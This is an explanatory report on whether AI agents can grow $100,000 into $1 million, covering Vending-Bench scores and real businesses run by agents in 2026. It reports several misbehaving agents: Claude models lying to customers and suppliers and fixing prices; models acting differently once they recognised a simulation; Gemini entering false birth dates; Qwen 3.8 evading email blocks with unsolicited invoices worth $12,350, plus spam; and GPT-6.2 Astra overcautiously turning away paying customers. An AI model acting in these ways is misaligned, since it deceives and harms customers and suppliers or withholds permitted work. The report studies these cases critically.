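The agent searches the internet for wholesalers and emails them to ask about products and prices. If it agrees to a price, it pays, and the goods arrive at a storage room. It then uses software tools to move them into the machine. Card payments reach its account automatically, but it has to collect cash itself. It can also write notes and set reminders, which it needs because a full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

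Some suppliers quote absurd prices, or offer a deal and then try to substitute a worse one, and even the honest ones bargain. Deliveries can be late, and a supplier that the agent has relied on for months can go out of business. Unhappy customers can write at any time to demand a refund.

A formula determines how many snacks the simulated customers buy. In the original version, a language model gave each product a normal price, a normal number of daily sales and a price elasticity, which measures how strongly sales respond to the price. Suppose a machine normally sells ten cans of cola a day at $2, and the elasticity is −1.5. If the agent raises the price by 20% to $2.40, sales fall by 30% to seven cans. If each can costs $1 wholesale, daily profit falls only from $10 to $9.80. The software also adjusts sales for the weekday, the month and the weather, increases them for a good variety of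 products, and adds random noise.

The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, usually averaged over five runs. Unsold stock does not count, which settles one question Suleyman left open.

### Breakdowns in the first version

The best model in 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of $2,218, counting unsold stock at its wholesale price. One person with no previous knowledge of the task tried it for five hours and finished with $844. The person completed only 67 simulated days, fewer than Sonnet usually did, but Sonnet also gained more per day. One inexperienced person is a very small sample for comparison.

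Sonnet was much less reliable than its average suggests. In its worst run, it sold nothing. It assumed an order had arrived because the expected delivery date had come, then couldn't stock the machine. Sonnet declared the business closed, where a person would have checked again later that day. When it noticed that the $2 fee was still leaving its account, it wrote to the FBI to report a financial crime. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, made a similar mistake and sent a supplier daily legal threats, eventually giving it one second to pay.

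Backlund and Petersson found little sign that a lack of memory caused these breakdowns. Sonnet stopped making sales an average of 51 days after its memory had filled up, and in tests with GPT-4o mini, agents with more memory did worse.

### Scores since then

Newer models rarely seem to fail in this way. According to Andon Labs, the best ones use their tools at a steady rate all year and show no decline in performance. They also find good prices by bargaining persistently or looking for better suppliers.

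The table shows the leading score at several points. The Gemini 3 Pro figure comes from Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), and the November figure comes from *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

| Date | Leading model | Average final balance | Multiple of the $500 stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478 | 11 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | 16 |
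| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | 22 |
| August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31 |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | 33 |

AI agents had therefore already grown their simulated money more than tenfold before Suleyman predicted in February 2026 that models would pass his test that year. If Gemini 4 Carbon's balance rose steadily, it passed $5,000 after about 100 days, which is within "a few months".

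The exact order at the top means little, because Gemini 4 Carbon's $970 lead over GPT-6 Astra is within the margin of plus or minus $1,074 that Andon Labs gives for Astra's score. Newer models don't always score higher. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, almost $2,000 less than Opus 5, and Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth in November with $9,628.

Current scores also leave plenty of room for improvement. Andon Labs calculated that a good strategy would make about $206 a day once the agent had studied its first two months of sales, or roughly $63,000 in the year, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, an AI-written summary. Gemini 4 Carbon made about a quarter of that. But the $63,000 is an estimate, and it would be more convincing if a person had actually earned it.

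### Lying and price-fixing

When Claude Opus 4.6 took the lead in February 2026, its methods attracted more attention than its score. Inc., an American business magazine, quotes Andon Labs as saying the model "took concerning actions more often than prior models". But the agent's instructions encouraged ruthlessness by directing it to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance.

According to Claude World's retelling of Andon Labs' account, Opus 4.6 promised a $3.50 refund to a customer called Bonnie, who had complained about an expired Snickers bar, but decided not to send it. At the end of the year, it listed avoiding refunds among its successful strategies and estimated that this had saved it hundreds of dollars. It also told a supplier that it bought from them exclusively, at more than 500 units a month, when it was also buying from competitors, and the supplier cut its prices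 by 40%.

The price-fixing took place in Vending-Bench Arena, a separate game in which several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email one another. Opus 4.6 persuaded all three rivals to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. When one rival ran out of stock, Opus 4.6 sold it goods at markups of 22% to 75%. Opus 4.6 made the $8,018 in other games, which had no rivals.

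Later models have behaved similarly. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, but it continued to lie to suppliers. In one run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower amounts. Andon Labs calls a false statement a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This rule is sensible because models often misremember prices.

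Agents don't always keep their agreements with each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it.

However, a model doesn't have to be dishonest to score well. According to Andon Labs, GPT-6 Astra never lied, and it earned nearly twice as much as Opus 4.6. Dishonesty doesn't guarantee a high score either. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, but it made less than Opus 4.7 on Vending-Bench 2. Results for honest models are also mixed. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models but earned less.

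Fixing prices with real competitors would break Suleyman's condition that the agent make its money legally, and a real supplier or customer could sue over some of the lies.

### Agents that know it's a simulation

Some of this conduct may be a reaction to being in a simulation. Opus 4.6 referred to "in-game time" in its planning, and Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund because the customers weren't real. In a talk recorded by AI Engineer (2026), Andon Labs acknowledged that models behave differently in simulation, and suggested either making the simulations more realistic or putting the models in the real world.

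These models might not all be honest with real customers. Fable 5 described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered passing it off as "market stabilization". However, it refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so.

Recognising the test can also lower a model's score. According to 新智元, Fable 5.2 recalled the Vending-Bench paper, including how the software calculates sales. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible trap and customers' complaints as possible exam questions. It placed only small orders, which didn't qualify for wholesale discounts, and paid 40% more than necessary for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks excessive caution explains only part of the poor result, since Fable 5.2 also bargained weakly and had trouble keeping track of things.

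### What the simulation leaves out

The agent never has to find out whether anyone wants its product. People already buy cola and crisps from vending machines, and the formula supplies customers from the first day. This is a large omission, because several of the first businesses in Andon Labs' trial with real money had made no sales by early December 2026.

The simulated agent also doesn't advertise. People walk past the machine, and the agent pays a flat $2 a day for the site. The drying-rack shop had to pay for every visitor, including those who bought nothing.

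The standard version has no competitors either. The Arena gives some idea of how much competition matters, because Andon Labs ran three models alone and then against each other.

| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the Arena | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

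Competing with two rivals cost GPT-6 Sol more than a quarter of its balance. An online shop may have hundreds of rivals, including established brands that can afford to undercut its prices for months.

Reputation seems to matter less in the simulation than it would in a real business. Andon Labs lists the weekday, season, weather and price as influences on sales, but doesn't mention how the agent has treated earlier customers. A real shop that kept refusing refunds would collect bad reviews, and a marketplace might suspend it. Opus 4.6 left hundreds of dollars in refunds unpaid, which could have cost a real shop far more than it saved.

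The agent also starts with a bank account, an email address and a storage room, and it doesn't have to prove to a bank or a marketplace who is responsible for the business. Its suppliers are language models, which may be easier to fool than an experienced wholesaler who asks to see an invoice.

The simulation partly accounts for the cost of computing. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the instructions mention a charge of $100 for every million tokens (words or parts of words) that the agent writes. The real computing bill is separate. GPT-6 Astra's was $810, which is only about 5% of its simulated profit but more than the entire $500 stake, so it couldn't have paid for the year's computing in advance. GPT-6 Sol could have, since it made almost as much money with $104 of computing.

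Other researchers have built simulations closer to Suleyman's test. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces a vending simulation with several sites, lists four simulations of online shops from 2026. One of them, E-Commerce Bench, has up to four shops that share a warehouse. The four simulations include more of the work of online retail, but a programmer still has to decide in advance how simulated customers respond to a product, which a real entrepreneur has to discover.

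### Why 33 times $500 isn't 33 times $100,000

A high score on Vending-Bench 2 is good evidence that an agent can pursue one goal through thousands of steps, bargain with suppliers and keep a machine stocked. In 2023, Suleyman said agents still lacked reliable memory and better planning, among other things, so these abilities are progress towards his test. However, the growth multiple makes the agents look much closer to passing than they are.

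Gemini 4 Carbon made about $16,000 from one machine. Starting with $100,000, it would still have had one machine and the same people walking past, so it might have finished with about $116,000, a gain of 16%. In 2025, Backlund and Petersson tested a larger starting balance on a smaller scale, giving GPT-4o mini $2,500 instead of $500. It sold only slightly more, although its results varied too much for a firm conclusion.

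An agent with $100,000 could run more machines. It would need about 56, each as profitable as Gemini 4 Carbon's, to gain $900,000 in a year, and two or three times as many to do it in a few months. The $100,000 would easily cover the first orders, at $500 a machine. But the agent would also have to find sites, persuade their owners to accept a machine, and hire people to restock the machines, whereas in the simulation it gets a working machine on a busy street for $2 a day.

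## What has happened when AI agents ran real businesses?

Vending-Bench 2 gives an agent paying customers from its first simulated day. An agent running a real business has to find its own, and in trials during 2026 most agents found very few.

The trial closest to Suleyman's test is Make Me a Million-Bench, whose first results Andon Labs published on 5 December 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses, with $1,000 for each. After 77 hours, all 15 businesses had lost money.

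### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

The agents came up with their own ideas, built websites, bought advertising and sold to real customers, according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that each business had a US bank account, a debit card, a Stripe payment account, web hosting, a browser and email, and that its agent could start other agents to share the work. Faisal adds that the rules banned cold outreach (contacting strangers to sell them something) and required easy refunds, delivery within 24 hours, and a product that customers couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

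The delivery rule excludes products like the drying rack, which takes a factory weeks to make. Fable's businesses included Same Day Funeral Programs and Translated by Tomorrow. Businesses like these don't have to wait for imported stock, so their money could in principle grow much faster than a retailer's. But they would need a positive return first, and none of the 15 businesses had one.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss | Smallest loss | Largest loss |
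|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 (Exhibit Volume) | $254 (Gathered Portrait) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 (Tacky & Bright) | $503 (Same Day Funeral Programs) |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 (Pine & Crew) | $311 (DayRun Print) |

Together the businesses took in $826 and lost $2,742. If the loss is spending minus revenue, they spent about $3,570, less than a quarter of the $15,000 they started with. Lack of money therefore didn't hold them back, and starting with $100,000 each would probably have made little difference in the same 77 hours.

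### Why the model that sold nothing came first

Andon Labs ranks the models by average profit, and Astra ranked first because it lost the least money. It spent only $65 per business on advertising, and Andon Labs says it won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". An agent that left all its money in the bank would have beaten every model in the trial.

According to 新智元, Andon Labs thinks Astra reached this conclusion more from pessimism than from data. The conclusion was still correct for a 77-hour trial, given how the other two models did. Acting on it would be a poor strategy over six months, because a business can lose money while it finds its first customers and earn it back later. Suleyman's test gives no credit for a small loss, so Astra's first place is weak evidence of which model is closest to passing.

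Astra was also cautious about things other than advertising. Faisal reports that it asked for human help 21 times and wouldn't agree to websites' terms of service for its businesses. It applied the 24-hour delivery rule so literally that it turned away paying customers. This kind of caution would matter less under the rules in Suleyman's essay, because a person could have accepted the terms of service in a few seconds.

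Gemini 4 Neon asked for the least help and completed tasks that the other models sent to a human. But it twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, and it promised customers things it didn't yet have. Fable refused to enter a false birth date, calling it "a false statement about identity". An agent can apparently get further without human help if it is willing to lie on forms, so a test that rewards independence gives agents an incentive to lie.

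It isn't clear how much of the work people did. Faisal says the rules allowed no human help, but he also describes agents passing tasks to a human. The number of requests Astra made doesn't show how often people fulfilled them.

### What Fable's 11 sales cost

Fable was the only model that sold steadily. Most of its revenue came from two products. Rescheck Desk sold four energy-code reports, which builders need for permits, for $316, an average of $79 each. Same Day Funeral Programs sold two orders for $338, an average of $169 each. The other five sales, four of them by a business called Santa Picked Up, brought in about $44 altogether.

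Fable seems to have done best when it sold something people needed urgently for a practical reason. Rescheck Desk took in $316 and lost $134, so it must have spent about $450. At the same price, six sales instead of four would have covered that. Same Day Funeral Programs took in slightly more but spent about $840 and had the largest loss of all 15 businesses.

All 12 sales in the trial came through Google Ads. Fable turned 1.7% of ad clicks into purchases, while Faisal gives about 4% as typical for businesses run by people. At 1.7%, 11 sales take about 650 clicks. At 4%, the same clicks would have produced about 26 sales and, at Fable's average price, roughly $1,640 in revenue. Its five businesses spent about $1,710, so Fable would have come close to breaking even if the extra orders cost almost nothing to fulfil.

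Fable's true conversion rate is probably below the typical 4%, although luck matters with only 11 sales. If its true rate were 4%, the chance of making 11 or fewer sales from 650 clicks would be well under 1%. But the difference may have more to do with the businesses than with the AI. The businesses were new and had no reviews or reputation, while the typical 4% presumably includes many established shops. They also opened on Cyber Monday, one of the busiest days of the year for American online shops, when there are many customers but also many rival advertisers.

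According to Faisal's summary, Andon Labs concluded that leading models can't yet run a profitable business on their own but are getting close. Fable's figures partly support this if "close" means close to breaking even before computing costs, which Andon Labs didn't publish. The agents in Bottleneck Labs' trial of seven models each used about $400 of computing in 72 hours. At that rate, 15 businesses would have used about $6,400 in 77 hours, more than twice their combined losses. The real figure could be very different because the models and the amount of work differed.

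### Seven agents that found 11 visitors

The seven agents in Bottleneck Labs' trial had far fewer rules. Each had $300, full control of a computer, a Stripe account, an email address and search tools. The instruction was "Make as much money as you can, starting now." The agents earned nothing in 72 hours, apart from $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself.

The agents made 27,053 tool calls (single actions such as a search or a command), but their adverts were shown only 76 times and their websites had 11 genuine visitors in total. Fable needed about 59 clicks for each sale. At that rate, the seven businesses would most likely have sold nothing to 11 visitors. The agents' marketing reached so few people that the $0 result is almost no evidence about the quality of their products.

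The agents sent 2,797 emails instead of advertising. Grok 4.5 set up a résumé-rewriting service called ApplyBoost and collected about 780 email addresses from job seekers' posts on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Some recipients told it to stop. One started a public discussion asking whether anyone else was getting the spam, which was arriving about three times a day.

Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 offered to check the quality of programmers' public code. It first emailed them free reports. When its email provider stopped accepting its messages, it bought a subscription with a second provider and sent another 113 emails before that account was blocked too. It then got around the limits by using Stripe, which automatically emails invoices to customers. It sent strangers 50 invoices of between $49 and $599, totaling $12,350.

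Qwen 3.8 had considered whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive, but decided that the invoices were legitimate because the recipients had already received a free report. Grok 4.5 used the same method for another $81, bringing the total to $12,431. When Bottleneck Labs found out, it stopped both agents and cancelled every invoice.

If even a few recipients had mistakenly paid Qwen 3.8's bills for work nobody ordered, it would have finished with the highest balance in the trial. A test based only on the bank balance would have counted that as success. Suleyman's condition that the agent make its money legally would probably exclude such payments, since these bills are much harder to defend than honest marketing emails.

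Some agents did less harm. GPT-5.6 Sol offered to repair companies' web pages within 48 hours and got no reply to its first 20 messages. The agent running on Muse was idle for more than 40 hours in a row. Qwen 3.8 also had one small success. It gave a programmer a free code check in exchange for a post on X, and he wrote that he found it useful.

### An agent with an existing app

Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes an earlier trial in which the agent started with a finished product, which should be easier than starting without one. It took over GutCheck, a simple iPhone app with 61 users, and had $350, a computer and 24 hours to make the business grow as much as possible. The app finished with 66 users and no new revenue.

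The agent began sensibly. It checked the cash, users and subscriptions, found several ways to improve the app, and decided that looking for users was a better use of its time. It then spent most of the day looking for somewhere to promote the app. It couldn't post on Reddit or on Product Hunt, a site for new products, and login errors at Apple and Meta made it hard to create adverts.

The agent also wrote to Jeffrey Roberts, who founded a support group for people with irritable bowel syndrome, asking to promote the app on the group's forum. Roberts agreed, but a check that blocks automated visitors stopped the agent from posting. It then asked Roberts to post for it, and he did. An ordinary marketer could have posted the message themselves in a few minutes.

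With few options left, the agent paid $99.50 for 50 people to test the app, in a campaign that gave them an incentive to buy it. This would have increased the number of users and the revenue without improving the business. In the last 12 hours, the agent changed the price six times, starting with a discounted plan at $4.99 a year and ending with a free app.

A total of $99.50 left the agent's accounts. Bottleneck Labs reported a loss of $447 in its headline, and the other $350 or so is presumably the cost of running the model.

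Some of the trouble came from the bank's broken system for issuing virtual cards, which Bottleneck Labs admits it hadn't tested well enough. But the agent also logged in to another card service with the wrong email address and failed to notice that its web browser had used up the computer's memory. The computer eventually restarted, and the agent lost three hours.

Suleyman wrote in 2023 that developers were still building the interfaces an agent would need for banking and ordering. This trial shows how much those interfaces matter, because an agent that can't log in to an advertising site can't use whatever it knows about marketing. Andon Labs' agents could buy Google adverts in December, and all of their sales came from those adverts.

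### Vending machines in offices

Agents have done better with real vending machines. In 2023, the HustleGPT experiment needed a person to carry out GPT-4's instructions. Two years later, in Project Vend, a Claude agent managed a vending machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It did badly at first, making poor business decisions and having an identity crisis, according to Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*.

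In June 2026, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that after six months the machine had done so well that it became a bit boring. After a year, he didn't think humans could do much better.

This is the most favourable claim anyone at Andon Labs has made about a real business, but the machine had advantages that an online shop doesn't. It stood in an office full of people who worked in AI and would walk past it every day. Petersson's remark doesn't include a profit figure or a comparison with a machine run by a person.

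Fortune describes the idea as an agent running the business with no human input, but Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) gives a more precise account. By then, the company had seven machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, and the agents made all the business decisions, including prices and suppliers. People at Andon Labs could help with ordering and with physical tasks such as restocking, but they charged the agent a fee. This is a sensible way to handle human help because the fee reduces the agent's profit.

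### A shop with $100,000

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, and put an agent named Luna in charge. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. The money equals the starting sum in Suleyman's test, but the target is much lower. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

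Luna runs on Claude models and has access to the shop's bank account, email, bookkeeping and security cameras. It orders the stock, sets the prices, hires the staff and plans their shifts. People serve the customers and fill the shelves. Customers can talk to Luna on a telephone in the shop.

The first weeks went poorly. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) describes empty front windows, no sign on the building, and an odd mix of goods that included two boxes of a game, four copies of a book about mushrooms and many candles. There were no price tags. Schäfer reports that Luna wanted customers to ask for every price by telephone, but the staff eventually ignored this and labelled the goods themselves. Luna still set the prices, and charged $48 for a book with a printed price of $25.

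After about four months, just under $62,000 of the $100,000 remained. The shop had sold 800 items, six or seven a day, for about $25,000, or roughly $31 each. The computing for Luna had cost about $26,000, slightly more than the shop's revenue. Schäfer doesn't make clear whether the $38,000 drop in funds includes the computing. If it doesn't, the experiment had cost about $64,000.

Part of the problem is that Luna orders much of its stock from Amazon, where its customers can shop too. It also struggled with routine paperwork, and an employee complained that a human manager would have got the permit for the awning and the sign long ago. But Luna also made room for local artists and traders to sell tea, ceramics and children's books, and negotiated the terms with them. That gives customers a reason to visit that Amazon can't easily match.

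The whole loss can't fairly be blamed on the AI. New shops often lose money in their first months, and nobody gave a human manager the same budget and lease for comparison. The people at the shop also may not have been trying hard to make money. In Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), the store lead said, "We're not pushing sales," and described the aim as seeing what goes right and what goes wrong.

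### How Luna dismissed an employee

In August 2026, Luna's shop dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. People were involved at every important point, although news reports presented this as the first time an AI had fired a person at the shop. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written and needed a reminder before it acted. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Luna then gave repeated warnings and recommended dismissal, and that humans reviewed the decision and carried it out.

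A human review is reasonable when someone's job is at stake, and Suleyman's essay allows human approval. The reminder is a bigger problem for his test, because if an agent enforces its own policy only after somebody prompts it, that person is doing part of the manager's job. Pandey also reports that the experiment highlighted AI agents' difficulty acting without direct prompts, even though Luna has instructions to take the initiative around the clock.

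### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026 with a budget of $21,000. Mona, an agent that ran on Google's Gemini, managed the café. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that by 12 May the café had sold $5,700 of food and drink and used up more than $16,000 of the budget.

Mona was good at setting up the café. It arranged electricity and internet, advertised the jobs, obtained permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. It was much worse at placing regular orders. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits for a café with only a few employees.

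Willison (2026) describes some of the stranger orders. Mona bought 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. When the staff pointed this out, it suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. To avoid wasting fresh tomatoes, it ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for sandwiches. The baristas put the most useless purchases on a shelf that customers could see and called it the Hall of Shame.

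Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs attributed the repeated orders to Mona's limited context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Once an old order no longer fitted in the window, Mona couldn't take it into account when placing new ones. The limit explains the gloves and napkins better than the eggs, because checking whether the café could cook eggs didn't require information about earlier orders.

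In May, Andon Labs hoped that the losses came mainly from setup costs, but the café was still unprofitable in November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports fewer than ten purchases on most days. Even at $10 each, ten purchases would bring in only $100, about half of the café's daily average in its first month. On many days, the computing for Mona cost at least as much as the café took in, leaving nothing to cover coffee or wages.

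### How far the agents were from breaking even

The drying-rack shop turned every dollar it spent into $1.20. An agent would need to turn every dollar into about $1.70 in each six-week cycle to pass Suleyman's test in half a year. The table shows how much the real businesses got back for each dollar they spent, excluding computing costs where the reports list them separately.

| Business | Revenue | Spending | Revenue per dollar spent |
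|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2's five businesses | $698 | $1,711 | $0.41 |
| Gemini 4 Neon's five businesses | $128 | $1,410 | $0.09 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra's five businesses | $0 | $447 | $0 |
| Bottleneck Labs' seven agents | $0 | $360 | $0 |
| GutCheck, 24 hours | $0 | $99.50 | $0 |
| Andon Market, about four months | $25,000 | $63,000 | $0.40 |
| Stockholm café, first month | $5,700 | $16,000 | $0.36 |

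These are rough estimates. The figure for Andon Market is right only if its revenue went back into the $100,000 budget, and the figure for the café is right only if $16,000 was its total spending. Both had bought equipment or stock that could still be useful later, so their ratios look worse than they would in an established business. This applies much less to the online businesses, which sold things like documents and didn't need to equip or stock a shop.

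The best of the 15 online businesses, Rescheck Desk, got back about 70 cents for each dollar it spent. To grow as fast as Suleyman asks, it would need to more than double that return and sustain it while spending far more on adverts. There may be too few builders looking for an energy-code report for that to be possible.

### What the companies behind the trials have at stake

Andon Labs earns most of its money by testing AI models for the leading laboratories before release, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*. It therefore benefits from attention and from results that the laboratories can use against each other. Sources reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once shared an Andon Labs result to mock Anthropic. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, sees no clear purpose for Andon Market except to market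 the company, and admits that writing about the firing helps with the marketing.

The company also has an interest in agents doing well, because the 15 businesses ran on Pion, its own platform for AI-run companies. Its reports of losses go against that interest, which makes them more believable than Petersson's praise for the vending machine. Schäfer notes that Andon Labs publishes Andon Market's finances and the instructions and models it uses, so outsiders can check some of what it reports.

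Bottleneck Labs is a smaller operation, and dramatic failures are good publicity for it. It puts the fake invoices and the spam in its headlines and invites readers to sign up for news of its next experiment. However, it has published the full record of what each of the seven agents did, so readers can check whether it reported only the worst moments.

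## What would a pass or a failure show about current AI?

The losses in the 2026 trials seem to support the common sceptical claim that systems built on today's language models will not become agents that reliably pursue open-ended goals in the real world. A goal is open-ended if nobody tells the agent which steps to take or how to tell whether a step is good. This claim goes further than some well-known criticism of AI hype. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, objects to treating AI as a highly autonomous, potentially superintelligent entity, but compares its importance to that of electricity and the internet.

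No single result could settle the sceptical claim. The claim is about what these systems will become, so next year's model might succeed even if this year's fails. It is also about reliability, so a sceptic could accept one pass and still expect the next ten attempts to fail. How much a result should change anyone's mind depends on how the agent passed or why it failed.

### What a pass would support

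An agent that passed under the essay's rules would almost certainly have planned over months, for example by reordering racks long before it knew how many it would sell. It would also have recovered from mistakes, because hardly any shop grows tenfold without a late shipment or a failed advert, and dealt with factories, customers and marketplaces that had no reason to make its work easy. A pass would therefore refute the view that language models can't do these things at all.

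Making a profit is weaker evidence that an agent can handle hostile strangers, because an ordinary shop might go months without a customer who tries hard to manipulate it. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue that standard benchmarks can both overstate and understate what AI can do, and they survey trials of AI on long, messy tasks. One is the second phase of Project Vend, in which Anthropic reported that the agent made a profit every week. Wall Street Journal staff who were testing the agent still talked it into giving everything away for free.

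A single pass would also be weak evidence of reliability. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues report that agents' average accuracy has improved greatly, while their reliability has improved much more slowly. One long trial can show the best an agent can do under good conditions, but an employer also needs to know how often it does badly.

A pass also wouldn't show competence in every field, since running a shop doesn't involve diagnosing patients or designing bridges. It wouldn't settle whether the AI understands anything. Someone who believes that language models only recombine text could accept the result without changing their mind, because that belief implies nothing about profits.

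A pass wouldn't show that the agent was safe, since one as dishonest as Qwen 3.8 might also make money. If anything, it would support Suleyman's worry that such agents could also pursue harmful goals.

### Why agents have failed so far

A failure supports the sceptics only if its cause lies in the model and is hard to fix. Blocked access to websites is the clearest example of a cause outside the model. When GPT-5.6 Sol took over the GutCheck app, its engineering impressed Bottleneck Labs, but websites kept blocking its attempts to promote the app. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues call obstacles like this incidental, because a person could remove them without doing any of the real work. Blocked access explains the GutCheck result fairly well, but Andon Labs' 15 businesses lost money even though they had bank accounts, payment systems and a browser.

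Caution trained into the model explains much of GPT-6.2 Astra's result. Faisal reports that the customers it turned away included a Santa actor who was available within the 24-hour delivery window. But caution does not seem to have been the main problem, because the boldest model, Gemini 4 Neon, asked for the least help and lost the most. Bottleneck Labs' agents also earned nothing from customers despite sending thousands of emails. A less cautious Astra would probably have made some sales, but there is no reason to think it would have made a profit.

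Poor memory harmed the two physical businesses, where Luna forgot its own attendance policy and Mona kept reordering gloves and napkins. Memory matters less in a trial that lasts three days. The best models can also manage a simulated vending machine for a year without their performance declining, so poor memory probably did not stop the online businesses from selling.

Lack of time is a better excuse for them, because 77 hours leaves little chance to learn from the first adverts and try again. But more time might not have been enough. The Stockholm café was still losing money after about seven months, and most of Bottleneck Labs' agents chose to sleep through most of the time they had.

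Perhaps people would have failed too, because there was no unmet demand to find with $1,000 in three days. Without a human comparison group, nobody can rule this out. But the agents' reasons for choosing their businesses were not promising. According to Bottleneck Labs, GPT-5.6 Sol chose something it could sell without inventing a product, and Grok 4.5 chose résumé rewriting because "people pay for that pain point immediately". Many people do pay for résumé rewriting, but any chatbot can also do it for them.

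That leaves weak judgement, which also showed up in an experiment in a very different field. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and extra computing for experiments. The papers' original authors graded what the agents wrote. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the graders firmly rejected both of the agents' papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6.

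Some details resemble the business trials. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction again. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the research. Both agents finished with hours to spare and more than half of the $3,000 unspent, much as Andon Labs' agents spent less than a quarter of their money. This is early evidence, because there were only two papers and the graders knew that an AI had written them. But when another company's model repeated the work for one of the papers, it had nearly all the same problems.

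Weak judgement about what to sell and how to reach buyers is therefore the most likely main cause of the failures, followed by blocked access. It would also explain why an agent did well with the vending machine in Anthropic's office, where it didn't have to find customers. Of the six possible causes, weak judgement best supports the sceptics' case, because giving the agent more access wouldn't fix it. But judgement may still improve with better models. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet spent nearly 80 hours stuck in one part of a Pokémon game, and few people would now take that as evidence of a permanent limit on agents.

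### Why success in mathematics hasn't carried over

In the same year that agents failed to sell funeral programmes at a profit, AI made extraordinary progress in mathematics. It could solve 40% of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems, at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. That month it seems to have solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million prize, though formal validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other open problems.

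*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. This is partly because of how developers train the models. Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward, requires a quick and trustworthy score for each attempt. A computer can check a formal proof, so a model can try thousands of approaches and discard those that fail, but an agent can't launch a product such as a drying rack a thousand times to find out which launch works best.

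Suleyman's test doesn't fit neatly on either side of this divide. A bank balance is easy to verify, but the result takes months, costs up to $100,000 and depends partly on luck. The difference between business and mathematics may therefore be the price and speed of feedback. If so, developers could narrow the gap with realistic simulations, although an agent trained on simulated customers might learn patterns that real buyers don't follow.

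There is better evidence that a gap exists than that it is growing. The three authors point to the rejected research papers, but one experiment can't show a trend, and the models in it, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, already have successors. They plan to repeat such experiments regularly, which is the right way to find out whether the gap is growing.

### The record of forecasts

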